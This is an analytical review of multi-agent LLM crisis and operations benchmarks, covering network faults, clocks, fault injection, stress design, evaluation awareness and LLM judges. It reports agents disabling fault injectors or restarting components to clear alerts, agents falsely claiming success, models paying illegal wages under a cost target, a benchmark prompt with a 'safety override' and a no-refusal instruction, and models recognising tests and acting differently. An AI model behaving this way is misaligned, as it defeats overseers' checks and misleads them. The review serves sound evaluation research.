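*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, October 2026) simulates perimeter defence with a network that really fails. Four defenders protect a region against two or four intruders for 40 seconds. Each defender can see intruders only within a 60-degree field of view and a range of 35 units, and depends on messages from teammates for the rest. Once per simulated second, each agent consults a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, about what to do next. A defender can chase an intruder, guard a station or scout, and conventional control software does the steering. A breach occurs when an intruder enters the region.

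The study compares three ways of dividing the work. In the commander team, one defender's model assigns everybody's tasks. In the consensus team, defenders bid for tasks, and an auction program settles conflicts. The independent team uses the same bids without the auction, so each defender takes the task it values most. Every team played 30 starting positions with each of the two numbers of intruders on five networks, for a total of 900 episodes across the three teams.

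Two of the networks lose 30 per cent of messages on average, but in different patterns. With independent loss, each exchange between two defenders has a 0.3 chance of failing, whatever happened before. With burst loss, a link switches between a good state that loses nothing and a bad state that loses 90 per cent of exchanges. In each round, a good link turns bad with probability 0.15 and a bad one recovers with probability 0.30. A link is therefore bad a third of the time (0.15 / (0.15 + 0.30)), which gives an average loss of 30 per cent.

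Defenders repeat what they know every tenth of a second, so losing one message has little effect. Long silences matter more, and bursts of lost messages make them more common. The chance of losing three exchanges in a row is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, when losses are independent, and 0.3 × (0.7 × 0.9)², or 11.9 per cent, when they come in bursts.

On another network, defenders can communicate directly only within 15 units, and teammates have to relay messages over longer distances. On the last network, a compromised defender reports an intruder's position as 10 units away from where it really is. The table gives the change in each team's breach rate compared with a perfect network, in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals.

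| Network | Commander | Independent | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent loss | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| Burst loss | +10 (−6 to +26) | +8 (−6 to +23) | 0 (−15 to +15) |
| False reports | +12 (−4 to +27) | +3 (−14 to +21) | +5 (−6 to +16) |
| Limited radio range | +18 (+1 to +36) | +12 (−3 to +26) | −2 (−13 to +10) |

A study with only independent loss would have suggested that an unreliable network makes little difference to any of these teams. With a limited radio range, however, the commander team's breach rate rose from 25 per cent to about 43 per cent. The form of the constraint can therefore determine the result, even when its average severity stays the same. The evidence is weaker for bursts, where the 10-point rise could be chance, but even the interval for radio range only just excludes zero.

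The commander team probably suffered most because reports have to reach the commander and orders have to reach the defenders. With a limited radio range, only 61 per cent of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. In the other two teams, a defender that is cut off can still act on its own bids. Connectivity alone would have been a misleading guide to which team suffered most. All the commander team's active defenders were connected in 61 per cent of rounds, against 14 per cent for the consensus team, because the decentralised teams spread out more.

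That last explanation, about spreading out, is inferred from how the teams behaved, and the study did not test it. Before they first saw an intruder, defenders in the decentralised teams spent about half their time scouting, while the commander's defenders almost always stayed at their stations. The commander's model assigned scouting in only 16 of 39,077 tasks, and intruders facing its team went unseen for 59 per cent of their active time, compared with 41 per cent against the consensus team. Some of the commander team's weakness is therefore unrelated to the network. With the false reports left out, intruders broke through in 32 per cent of the commander team's episodes, 29 per cent of the independent team's and 15 per cent of the consensus team's.

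The auction helped mainly by stopping defenders from duplicating work. On the perfect network, two or more independent defenders had the same task in 68 per cent of checks, while consensus defenders never did. But a conventional program did much of this coordination. When Ullah and colleagues let Flash-Lite set the weights in the bidding formula, the consensus team's breach rate rose from 15 to 53 per cent.

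The results also depend on the model. In episodes with false reports, intruders broke through in 4 of 60 when GPT-6.1 Sol was the commander and in 22 of 60 when Flash-Lite was. That comparison covers only the perfect network and false reports, so it doesn't show whether a stronger commander would cope with a short radio range.

Even this simulator leaves out sensor errors, and every defender always knows exactly where its teammates are, including those it can't reach by radio. These simplifications probably help all three teams, but the study can't show which team they help most.

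### Whether the world waits for the agents

The perimeter simulation also pauses whenever an agent consults its model. A call took a median of 2.0 seconds with Flash-Lite and 5.7 seconds with GPT-6.1 Sol, but used 0.1 seconds of simulated time. Ullah and colleagues paused the clock so that differences between teams would come from their decisions and not from response times. If the clock kept running, Sol could make about seven consecutive decisions in a 40-second episode, instead of 40 decisions, and might lose its advantage.

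In a turn-taking simulator, the simulated world doesn't change while a model thinks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a world that does. The agents use simulated phone apps, and some tasks have deadlines. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab and must order it if nobody replies within three minutes. The researchers ran the timed tasks both with the model's thinking time counted and with it removed.

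| Model | Success with the clock running | Success without thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.0% | 34.4% |

The two models' ranking reverses on timed tasks, so a turn-taking benchmark would have favoured the one that missed every deadline. When GPT-5's reasoning setting was raised from minimal to high, its success rate rose from 31.9 to 69.2 per cent on tasks that involve long sequences of actions, but fell from 5.2 per cent to zero on timed tasks. These are 2025 models, and extra reasoning would hurt a faster model less on timed tasks.

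The experiment doesn't show how delay affects a team of equals. *ARE* (2025), the paper on the underlying platform, explains that the other agents are part of the environment and not peers of the main agent. Delay could matter more in such a team, because agents wait for each other. In Agent Mars, the average emergency-response run took about nine seconds per message.

Pausing the simulator's clock while the team writes its plan can distort the result if the emergency develops quickly. The habitat-leak runs took about 27 seconds under the default settings. At 0.2 kPa a minute, the cabin would lose only 0.09 kPa in that time, so the pause has little effect on the result. The benchmark doesn't simulate finding and patching the leak, which would take much longer.

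*CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated organisation, points out that a running clock ties the score to how a provider serves the model. Froger and colleagues reduce this problem by pausing the simulation during each response and then advancing the clock by a simulated thinking time. In *CoworkerBench*, the clock advances only when the agent makes a call or chooses to wait. This makes runs easier to reproduce, but simulated colleagues can't confer among themselves without the agent. The provider's speed gets in the way of measuring coordination, but it matters to a buyer deciding whether to deploy the agents.

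Turn-taking can also make the pattern of activity unrealistic. In a city-scale study from June 2026, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents*, compared simulated volunteers with 6.6 million records of volunteering in Shenzhen, most of them from the COVID-19 pandemic period. They measured how unevenly people's activity was spread over time with the index

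B = (σ − m) / (σ + m),

where m is the average gap between a person's activities and σ is the standard deviation of those gaps. Perfectly regular activity gives −1, random timing gives about 0, and flurries separated by long silences give values closer to 1. Among volunteers with enough records to classify, 66.8 per cent had bursty activity, which required an index of at least 0.3 and a statistical test of the gaps.

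The researchers then asked 50 agents every daytime hour for 60 simulated days whether they wanted to take on a task. None of the agents was bursty, and the median burstiness index was −0.14. The median rose to about 0.37 after the researchers added a program that decides when to consult the model and makes further activity more likely for a while after each activity.

This result comes from the timing program, whose settings were taken from the real records. When Zhang and colleagues bypassed the model and accepted every proposed activity, the timing stayed much the same. Only 8 to 15 of the 50 agents were active enough to classify in the runs that combined the program with the model. The study concerns citizens rather than an operations team, but it suggests checking whether requests in a crisis benchmark arrive at a steady pace. If they do, the benchmark doesn't test how a team handles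 a surge.

### Faults from a list and faults in running software

The easiest way to test fault handling is to write the fault into the prompt. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did this with five fault types from a published list of multi-agent system failures. The researchers inserted each type into a chain of arithmetic steps 30 times and checked whether the final answer was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always recovered from a failed tool by doing the arithmetic itself. It recovered from an ambiguous instruction in 30 per cent of runs, and never from corrupted context, conflicting outputs or a premature action. Retrying didn't help with the last three because the fault was still there.

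The pattern was similar when the researchers presented the same calculation as a loan approval, although recovery from tool faults fell to 70 per cent. Errors also spread further in longer chains, but the design partly guarantees this, because each step uses the previous step's result.

The zeros may reflect the test's design more than the model's ability. In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues gave the model the correct earlier value and allowed it to fix mistakes, and it recovered from 67 per cent of the faults that produce no visible error. Without the correct value, it recovered from 8 per cent. The model seems to have had no evidence that a number was wrong. In a simulated power plant, a wrong number would eventually conflict with an instrument reading. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a single model ran the whole chain, so the experiment tests one agent's response to team-like faults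 rather than a team's.

A benchmark that runs software can test whether a repair works, because a bad repair leaves the application broken. In SREGym, the benchmark by Clark and colleagues, agents repaired 22 to 62 per cent of failures even after a wrong diagnosis. Some applied a standard remedy that happened to work, and others noticed that the fault persisted and tried something else.

A test on a live system can still be flawed. Clark and colleagues criticise two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, for running their fault injectors where an agent can find them and switch them off. In 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, repeatedly restarting components clears the alert without fixing the defect. These criticisms date from May 2026, and later versions of the benchmarks may have addressed them.

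Kubernetes, the software that manages the application in *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), may hide a fault by recovering automatically. The benchmark therefore confirms that each fault has taken effect before accepting it as a test case. Without that check, an agent could get credit for a repair it didn't make.

Compound failures are even harder. SREGym includes 34 problems from the two older benchmarks and 13 with new kinds of failure, such as hardware faults and failures with several interacting causes. The table shows how often agents both diagnosed and repaired the failure in runs without unrelated disturbances.

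| Agent | Problems from older benchmarks | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 57.8% | 15.4% |

In one of the new problems, the application gives up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. Under heavy traffic, a brief shortage of processing power makes requests time out together, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage ends. Agents usually found the faulty retry settings, and in one run they found the resource limit instead, but no agent identified both. Neither cause would produce the collapse alone, so a list of separate faults can't test whether agents recognize how the two combine.

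The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 13 new problems, each run three times. Claude Code even did better on these problems when the researchers added unrelated disturbances, scoring 48.7 per cent. The drop across all three agents is still large enough that success on single faults is a poor guide to success on compound ones.

*SRE-Marathon* adds the need to divide attention between faults. Faults arrive on a schedule while the agent is still working, and they can overlap and spread between services. The same random seed produces the same sequence of injected faults, so researchers can give two agents the same schedule. An agent that repairs the first fault slowly will face more faults at once. A benchmark that resets after every problem can't reproduce this effect.

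### Observation, action, transition and reward

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, offer a way to sort such omissions. They borrow it from robotics, where researchers have long trained machines in simulators and then watched them struggle outside. If ψₛ(π) is the score of a team π in simulation and ψᵣ(π) is its score on the same measure in reality, the gap is

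G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π).

The gap can come from what agents observe, what their actions do, how the world changes (the transition), or what the score rewards.

| Source of the gap | What may differ in reality | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Reports are incomplete, late or wrong | Perimeter defenders have perfect sensors |
| Action | Commands take effect late or imperfectly | A decision that took 5.7 seconds costs 0.1 |
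| Transition | The world changes in ways the simulator omits | The dust storm never drains a battery |
| Reward | The score omits costs or outcomes that matter | A plan gets credit for having an energy budget |

The paper's best evidence concerns observation. In a study that Liu and colleagues cite, models called software tools in response to requests in different languages. When the requests changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered values in Chinese where the tool expected English. An international crew could have the same problem with a team of agents that had been tested on a benchmark.

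Ullah and colleagues found another observation gap when they gave the defenders' models pictures of each object. When intruders were disguised as birds, GPT-6.1 Sol did not pursue them in about 60 per cent of its decisions, compared with 1 to 16 per cent before. Adding a one-sentence warning to the prompt reduced this to between 0 and 25 per cent. The test used only five starting positions, but the effect is large.

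Liu and colleagues set out a research agenda and don't measure how much each source contributes. Errors can also cancel out in the total, G. If perfect sensors make a simulation easier and a clumsy command format makes it harder, G may be close to zero even though the team would fail for different reasons in reality.

For a comparison between two teams, A and B, the size of either gap matters less than the difference between them:

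ψᵣ(A) − ψᵣ(B) = [ψₛ(A) − ψₛ(B)] − [G(A) − G(B)].

If both teams lose ten points outside the simulator, the comparison between them still holds. The perimeter study shows what happens when the losses differ. If its perfect network stands for the simulation and its limited radio range for reality, the commander team's share of episodes without a breach falls by 18 points outside the simulation, while the consensus team's rises by 2. A test on the perfect network would therefore understate the consensus team's advantage by 20 points (95 per cent interval: 2 to 38).

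## Checking what the stress consists of

A short radio range made the perimeter defenders' work harder, but that doesn't mean they were under stress. In people, stress is a response to demands that strain their capacity, and a benchmark controls only the demands. Wang writes that the interaction mechanisms in Agent Mars capture "how multidisciplinary teams align under stress". To judge a description like that, a reader needs to know what the designers changed to produce the stress and whether the models responded as a human team would.

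### What stress does to human teams

Psychologists have often found that stress narrows people's attention. In *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?*, Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999) proposed that stress also makes team members think less about the team and more about their own part of the job. In their experiment, stress narrowed members' team perspective, which predicted how well the team performed. When they controlled for perspective statistically, the effect of stress on performance became much weaker. Stress therefore seems to harm performance partly by narrowing team perspective, although a statistical control can't rule out some other change that accompanied the narrowing.

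Stress also affects who listens to whom. *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) tested a common view that authority moves to the top in a crisis, so that subordinates defer more and leaders listen less. The subjects were 78 students at a US Navy technical school. For each of 25 slides, a student judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white. He made a first choice, saw his partner's choice and then made a final one. The partner was a recording of a man whom the experimenters introduced as either a higher-ranking lieutenant or a lower-ranking seaman. Students in the stress condition expected tear gas to enter the room during the task, and believed that only their own final score would count for the team.

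When their partner disagreed, students of lower rank kept their own answer 57 per cent of the time without stress and 41 per cent with it. Among students of higher rank, the figure fell from 73 to 60 per cent. Both subordinates and leaders therefore deferred more under stress. The patterns had no right answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra deference was harmful, though in some jobs it can be. Driskell and Salas cite a flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer didn't take control.

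Sometimes a whole team stops understanding what is going on. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) analyses the Mann Gulch fire of 1949, which killed 13 men in Montana. A crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who arrive by parachute, was walking towards a river when the foreman, Wagner Dodge, saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead. The crew turned uphill, but the flames were soon moving towards them at 610 feet a minute. Dodge told the men to drop their tools, lit a fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down in the burnt patch, but none of them did. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two of the men who ran for the ridge escaped unburned.

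Weick argues that the men's understanding of the situation and the crew's structure of roles collapsed together. As the structure broke down, the men became more anxious and less able to make sense of the escape fire, the one thing that would have saved them. This is an interpretation of a single disaster and relies on a book whose author began gathering documents 27 years later. It is good evidence that such a collapse can happen, but not of how often.

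### What could have a counterpart in a language model

An agent with a long message history may overlook a warning in it, much as a frightened operator may overlook a gauge. But the agent's mistake may come simply from the length of the text. If so, the agent would miss the warning as often in a long history of routine messages as in an equally long history of alarms.

Loss of team perspective is easier to study because it shows up in the agents' messages. In the relief tests by Kim and colleagues, one agent started its own deliveries before telling its partners that the plan had changed. A psychologist might see the same behaviour in a stressed team member, but nobody had put this agent under special pressure. To attribute such behaviour to stress, researchers need to show that it happens less often in a calm version of the same task.

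The collapse of roles has the weakest counterpart in Agent Mars, where the roster and the router keep every role in place however bad the emergency becomes. The agents also accept whichever leader the software picks, so the benchmark can't show whether they would understand an order as strange as Dodge's at Mann Gulch, to lie down in the ashes. Obedience wouldn't show understanding either, because an agent that follows every order would have obeyed Dodge but would also have carried on with the fatal test at Chernobyl.

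Driskell and Salas checked whether the threat of tear gas had caused stress, and found that students who expected the gas were more likely than the others to report feeling panicky. Asking a language model whether it feels panicky would be a poor check, because it can write about panic just because the prompt describes an emergency. It is better to check the log for whether the intended demand reached the agents, for example whether the extra alerts arrived while they were still working on the first one.

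### Load, degraded conditions and wording

Benchmarks use "stress" for at least three kinds of change, which can have different effects and call for different remedies.

| What the designers change | Examples | What a drop in the score may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Load | More alerts at once, less time, a longer message history | The team can't keep up or loses track of information |
| Degraded conditions | Lost messages, faulty tools, missing staff | The team depends on something that has failed |
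| Wording | "Emergency", "act with urgency", lives at stake | The models respond to the tone of the prompt |

Agent Mars's emergency-response scenario combines all three. The load comes from three alerts arriving together. The degraded condition is that Earth is unavailable, though this is only stated in the prompt. The prompt also uses emergency language, such as "compound alert" and "authority-to-stop".

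Comparing this scenario with a calmer one doesn't isolate any of the three. In Wang's test of backup operators, with the backups switched on, the emergency response took 299 seconds on average and daily operations took 188. The two scenarios also have different tasks, participants and deliverables, so the extra 111 seconds can't be attributed to stress.

A cleaner test would keep the same fault and vary each kind of stress separately. With two levels of each, the emergency-response scenario would need eight versions. At 20 runs per version and 299 seconds per run, the test would take about 13 hours. The Navy experiment has a similar weakness. It introduced the threat of tear gas and the extra responsibility together, so it can't show which made the students defer.

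### Experiments that vary the pressure

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) shows why wording needs its own category. Pairs of agents had to agree on a deal before a real deadline. In one condition, the agents were told the time limit only once. In another, they also saw a numeric countdown. In the third, every turn included a short reminder that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency, but did not state how much time was left.

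The agents closed the most deals with the urgent reminder, fewer with the countdown and the fewest when they were told the limit only once. With a limit of 360 seconds, the reminder's advantage over the countdown was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The agents apparently had trouble using information about time to change their strategy, while the vague reminder was enough to make them hurry.

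This can mislead a reader in two ways. A strict time limit may put little pressure on agents that don't keep track of time, and urgent wording may change agents' behaviour even when they have enough time. In this experiment the agents closed more deals, which looks like an improvement, but the deals may not have been good. In an emergency, the same haste could lead a team to skip a safety check.

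*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) includes a preliminary test that varies load and degraded conditions separately. Agents planned trips under a set of constraints. Longer tasks and noisy tools each lowered the share of constraints they satisfied. Compliance with the user's explicit requirements fell more than compliance with commonsense ones, so an itinerary could look reasonable and still ignore what the traveller had asked for. Similarly, a crisis plan could read well but exceed the power budget.

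The paper describes both the longer task and the noisy tool as pressure. But a longer task also gives an agent more chances to forget a requirement, and a noisy tool gives it worse information. These effects are a simpler explanation for lower scores, since either would lower the scores of a system that did not respond to pressure.

A matched control helps with this problem. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), agents made business decisions in simulated economies. In one, they set wages under a cost target that became stricter every ten periods until it reached 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five of the eight models then paid an illegal wage, and the other three kept to the minimum. In the control condition, the target never fell below the minimum, and the agents stayed within the law throughout. In a second economy, violations likewise appeared only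 once no lawful trade could meet the target.

Since only the target differed between the conditions, this is good evidence that the target caused the violations. But the pressure here doesn't fit any of the three categories. The agents had no extra events to handle, their tools worked, and they could meet the stricter target only by breaking the law. The experiment shows which of two conflicting demands each model put first, but it isn't evidence that models become careless when they are busy.

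The study also reports that compliance collapsed within a single phase rather than gradually. As the paper acknowledges, this is partly a result of the design, because the target moved in steps. Once a step made the target impossible to meet lawfully, the agents faced the same conflict in every decision of that phase. A target that tightened a little each period might have produced a different pattern.

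A crisis scenario can contain the same kind of conflict without the prompt making it explicit. If a prompt requires full power for life support but also sets a strict limit that makes this impossible, a rule violation shows how the agents rank the two requirements. Researchers can find such cases by checking whether any allowed plan meets all the requirements.

### Replaying Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

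Another approach is to build human responses to stress into the agents. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) replayed the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents with teams of three agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2. The purpose was to study how human crews fail, so agents that solved the problem quickly would not have been useful.

Each agent played a member of the historical crew. Its role prompt described the person's knowledge, duties, rank and tendencies under stress, such as deferring to authority or sticking to an existing diagnosis. At the start of each round, the agents received the next events at the plant from the historical timeline. A round represented about ten minutes at Three Mile Island and two at Chernobyl.

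The role prompts were not enough to keep the agents in character. After every round, a language-model moderator compared what each agent had said with its role and the historical record. If an agent had strayed, the moderator sent it a correction for the next round, outside the shared conversation. The table shows how often the moderator corrected each kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour corrected | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
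|---|---|---|
| Recognising the problem or starting recovery too early | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| Abandoning the crew's mistaken view for a more rational one | 22.5% | 13.9% |
| A junior agent challenging a senior one too assertively | 8.9% | 7.9% |

It isn't clear what these are percentages of. Xiao and colleagues describe the 22.5 per cent as a share of all the moderator's interventions, but the three figures add up to only 49.5 per cent for Three Mile Island and 23.6 per cent for Chernobyl. The figures may instead be shares of the agents' turns or of the rounds.

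In the Three Mile Island scenario, the agents tended to abandon the mistaken diagnosis in rounds 9 to 12, which cover the period when the real crew was receiving the strongest evidence against it. Xiao and colleagues conclude that, without the moderator, the agents would have revised their diagnosis sooner than the crew did. The study's most useful finding about stress is probably that the agents kept drifting towards more sensible behaviour even when instructed to behave like a stressed crew. The accident is famous, so they may also have remembered the correct diagnosis.

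After each run, a separate scoring agent, also running on DeepSeek-V3.2, read the log and scored the run on five measures, including how long the team took to reach the right diagnosis and what share of its procedural decisions were wrong. A run passed if it met every historical criterion that applied to the accident. The scoring agent produced unusable output for 7 of the 30 Three Mile Island runs, and 10 of the remaining 23 passed (43.5 per cent). For Chernobyl, 10 of 19 usable runs passed (52.6 per cent).

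According to the paper's abstract, the simulated Three Mile Island crew took 134.8 minutes to reach the diagnosis, against 138 in reality. That figure is an average over only the 10 runs that passed, and a run could pass only if its delay was between 100 and 170 minutes. Selecting runs this way hardly changed the average, which was 133.8 minutes over all 23 usable runs, but it would normally be a serious flaw because it guarantees a rough match with history. All 23 delays fell between 130 and 140 minutes, and the runs that failed did so because of their share of wrong procedural decisions.

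More seriously, the moderator discouraged the behaviour that would have shortened the delay. An agent that reached the right diagnosis early received a private note steering it back to the historical one. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless say the delay emerged from the agents' interaction and not from scripting. To support that, they would need to compare runs with and without the moderator. They report that agents behaved less like the real crews in pilot runs without a moderator, but they give no figures.

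The narrow range of delays is puzzling. Round 12 ended after about 120 simulated minutes, so if an agent found a better explanation in rounds 9 to 12, the delay should have been shorter than 130 minutes. The corrections didn't delete anything from the log. Perhaps the agents questioned the old diagnosis without naming the right one, or perhaps they named it and the scoring agent missed it.

The scores for suppressed dissent have a similar weakness. They were 100 per cent in all 42 usable runs, which Xiao and colleagues regard as strong evidence that the simulation captures how hierarchy silences people. But the role prompts included deference, and the moderator corrected juniors who spoke up too firmly. Because the scores never varied, they also can't show what makes suppression better or worse.

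A designer who writes stress into a role prompt has to decide in advance how stress changes behavior. One who believed that leaders stop listening in a crisis would write rigid leaders, even though the higher-ranking Navy students listened more under threat. Xiao and colleagues had historical grounds for including a domineering chief in their Chernobyl replay, and a replay like theirs can help illustrate how an accident unfolded. But it can't show that a team of agents would break down in the same way on its own, and the need for a moderator suggests that this team wouldn't have.

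### Prompts that announce a script or a fiction

In the Navy experiment, no tear gas entered the room. The students deferred more because of what they believed, so a participant who didn't believe the story might not have deferred more. If urgent wording is supposed to affect a language model in a similar way, it matters whether the model treats the emergency as real.

The wording of the Agent Mars prompts gives a model a reason to conclude that nothing is at stake. The emergency prompt begins, "You are running the EMERGENCY RESPONSE script". Twelve of the 13 prompts call the scenario a script, and the other calls it a drill. A model won't necessarily draw that conclusion, because "script" can also mean a standard procedure, and a real base would hold drills too.

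*Crisis-Bench* (Lin, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tests one agent over seven simulated days as the communications chief of a company in trouble. It has 80 storylines. In one, 47 people have died of overdoses of a painkiller, and the agent knows that the company hid a trial showing a high rate of dependency. Each day the agent decides what to tell the public, another model scores the statement, and a formula turns the scores into a share price.

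The prompt tells the agent that it is in a "controlled academic experiment" and that every company and event is "entirely fictional". It also says that refusing to answer would ruin the experiment, and tells the agent to be Machiavellian if necessary. Lin and colleagues added this introduction because the subject is ethically sensitive. The results therefore show how models act when they have been told that nobody can get hurt. A model that hides the trial here might disclose it if it believed that real patients were still taking the drug.

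Two Claude 4.5 models refused the role on ethical grounds. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training makes models useless for professions that require discretion. But the prompt's introduction may be part of the cause, because it includes a "safety override" and an instruction not to refuse, and people use similar phrases to try to trick models into harmful behaviour. Running the same storylines without the introduction would show whether the models refuse because of the job or because of how the prompt presents it.

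### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model may recognise a test even if the prompt doesn't mention one, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this can miss a great deal. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and the later Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But the rate at which the models raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6.

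Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six open-weight models. They looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes test questions from ordinary conversations. In every model, the best layer separated the two with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses showed no written sign of awareness of being tested. Whether a prompt looked like a test internally also barely predicted whether the model would say so, with correlations below 0.19.

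The internal pattern may partly reflect differences in style, because the test questions came from benchmarks and the conversations from real users. The judge that looked for written signs of awareness also had instructions to choose the lower category when in doubt. Still, when Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the pattern in four of the models, those written signs generally became more common, which suggests that the pattern is related to recognising tests.

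Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. The table shows how often the sign appeared with no extra instruction and when the prompt said the interaction was an evaluation.

| Material | No extra instruction | Told it is an evaluation |
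|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 90.8% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.0% | 94.3% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks for agents) | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Agentic Misalignment (agents tempted to misbehave) | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 7.7% | 62.1% |

The second column shows that on agent tasks, the closest thing here to a crisis benchmark, the sign hardly ever appeared even when the prompt openly announced a test. Its absence in the first column therefore doesn't show that the model took those tasks for real. Before this training, the same model had mentioned the purpose of the test in 13.5 per cent of the Agentic Misalignment cases. Donnelly and colleagues also tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, but none could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

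Whether a model recognises a test matters only if recognition changes the model's behaviour, and studies have found different results on whether this happens. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. They also cite other work in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) made a similar change to the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. Abdelnabi and Salem altered test awareness inside models and found effects that differed in size and direction between models.

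These results may be compatible, since a model that recognizes a test could answer factual questions as usual but be more careful about breaking rules. If so, test awareness would matter more for a crisis benchmark that counts safety violations than for one that checks whether a plan has the right sections. The disagreement could equally come from the choice of models, so a result from one model is weak evidence about another.

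Agents' awareness that the crisis is simulated is less of a problem when comparing two settings, because it may affect both equally. It could still distort the comparison if awareness spreads further in one setting than the other. For instance, one agent's note that "this is only a drill" could reach the whole team with shared memory on, but might go no further with it off. Researchers could check for this by searching the shared notes for such remarks and by rerunning both settings with the words "script" and "drill" removed from the prompts.

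## Checking the score and the size of the difference

Suppose two teams in Agent Mars's dust-storm scenario each write an energy budget, and the first team's budget would drain the battery halfway through the storm. A program that checks only for the required sections would pass both. A language model judging the plans might notice the mistake if it does the sum. In a simulator that tracked the battery, the first team's base would lose power. The meaning of a difference between two teams' scores therefore depends on how the benchmark scores a run, and the difference means little unless it is larger than the variation between runs with the same setup.

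### Required sections, a model's verdict, and the simulated world

Checking which sections a plan contains takes little effort, and the same text always gets the same score. The score can support a claim that a team produced a complete plan, but not that the plan was any good.

A language-model judge can assess a plan's content but is easily misled by the plan's wording. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service agents, using a database to check whether each agent had really changed the booking or issued the refund. In the airline and retail tasks, nearly half of the failed runs ended with the agent claiming success. Five judge models read a sample of the runs under several sets of instructions, one of which included the full task specification. A judge's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen false claim as more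 suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. No judge scored above 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5.

The judges seem to have relied on confident closing language. Runs that contained words such as "successfully" got higher completion ratings whether or not the agent had done the work. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the text contained useful clues. But Advani could train that classifier only because the database already showed which claims were false. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

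In telecoms tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3 per cent of failures involved a false claim. That could be encouraging for crisis teams in which one agent verifies another's work, although the telecoms tasks differed from the rest in other ways too.

A judge can also appear to detect faults that it can't see. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and a script that always handles requests correctly, then inserted one fault at a time into the script's runs. In one case, the agent issued a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible, but its final reply was the same as in the correct run. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of the faults in four categories of this kind. It flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often, so its flags didn't distinguish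 faulty runs from correct ones. A second, smaller judge flagged 99 per cent of all faults, but it also flagged all 100 correct runs.

The first model did much better when it was given every step and told to check each one. It detected every fault in those four categories and flagged none of the correct runs, but it still rarely detected an invented promise in the final reply. The faults were artificial and the models were small, but anyone can apply the same test to a crisis benchmark. For example, a tester could take a log of a sound response, remove the step in which the team verifies the life-support margins, and see whether the judge's verdict changes.

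A judge's verdicts also depend on how its instructions are worded. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models several versions of the same grading instructions. With identical instructions, repeated verdicts agreed almost perfectly (0.89 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect). With reworded instructions, average agreement fell to between 0.26 and 0.69, depending on the task. Human graders who used the same reworded instructions scored 0.80. The models were most consistent when checking whether an answer followed from given evidence, and less so on broad questions of quality. A judge should therefore be more reliable on whether a plan exceeds the base's available power than on whether the team coordinated well.

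*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a judge helps most when it reads evidence the worker did not use. In a crisis benchmark, for example, the judge could compare the team's account of the battery with the simulator's record.

A state-based score comes from what happened in the simulated world, so persuasive text can't raise it directly. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people graded 120 runs of agents that operate desktop software. A program that read the application's state matched their grades on 113 runs, while a language-model judge with the same checklist matched them on 95.

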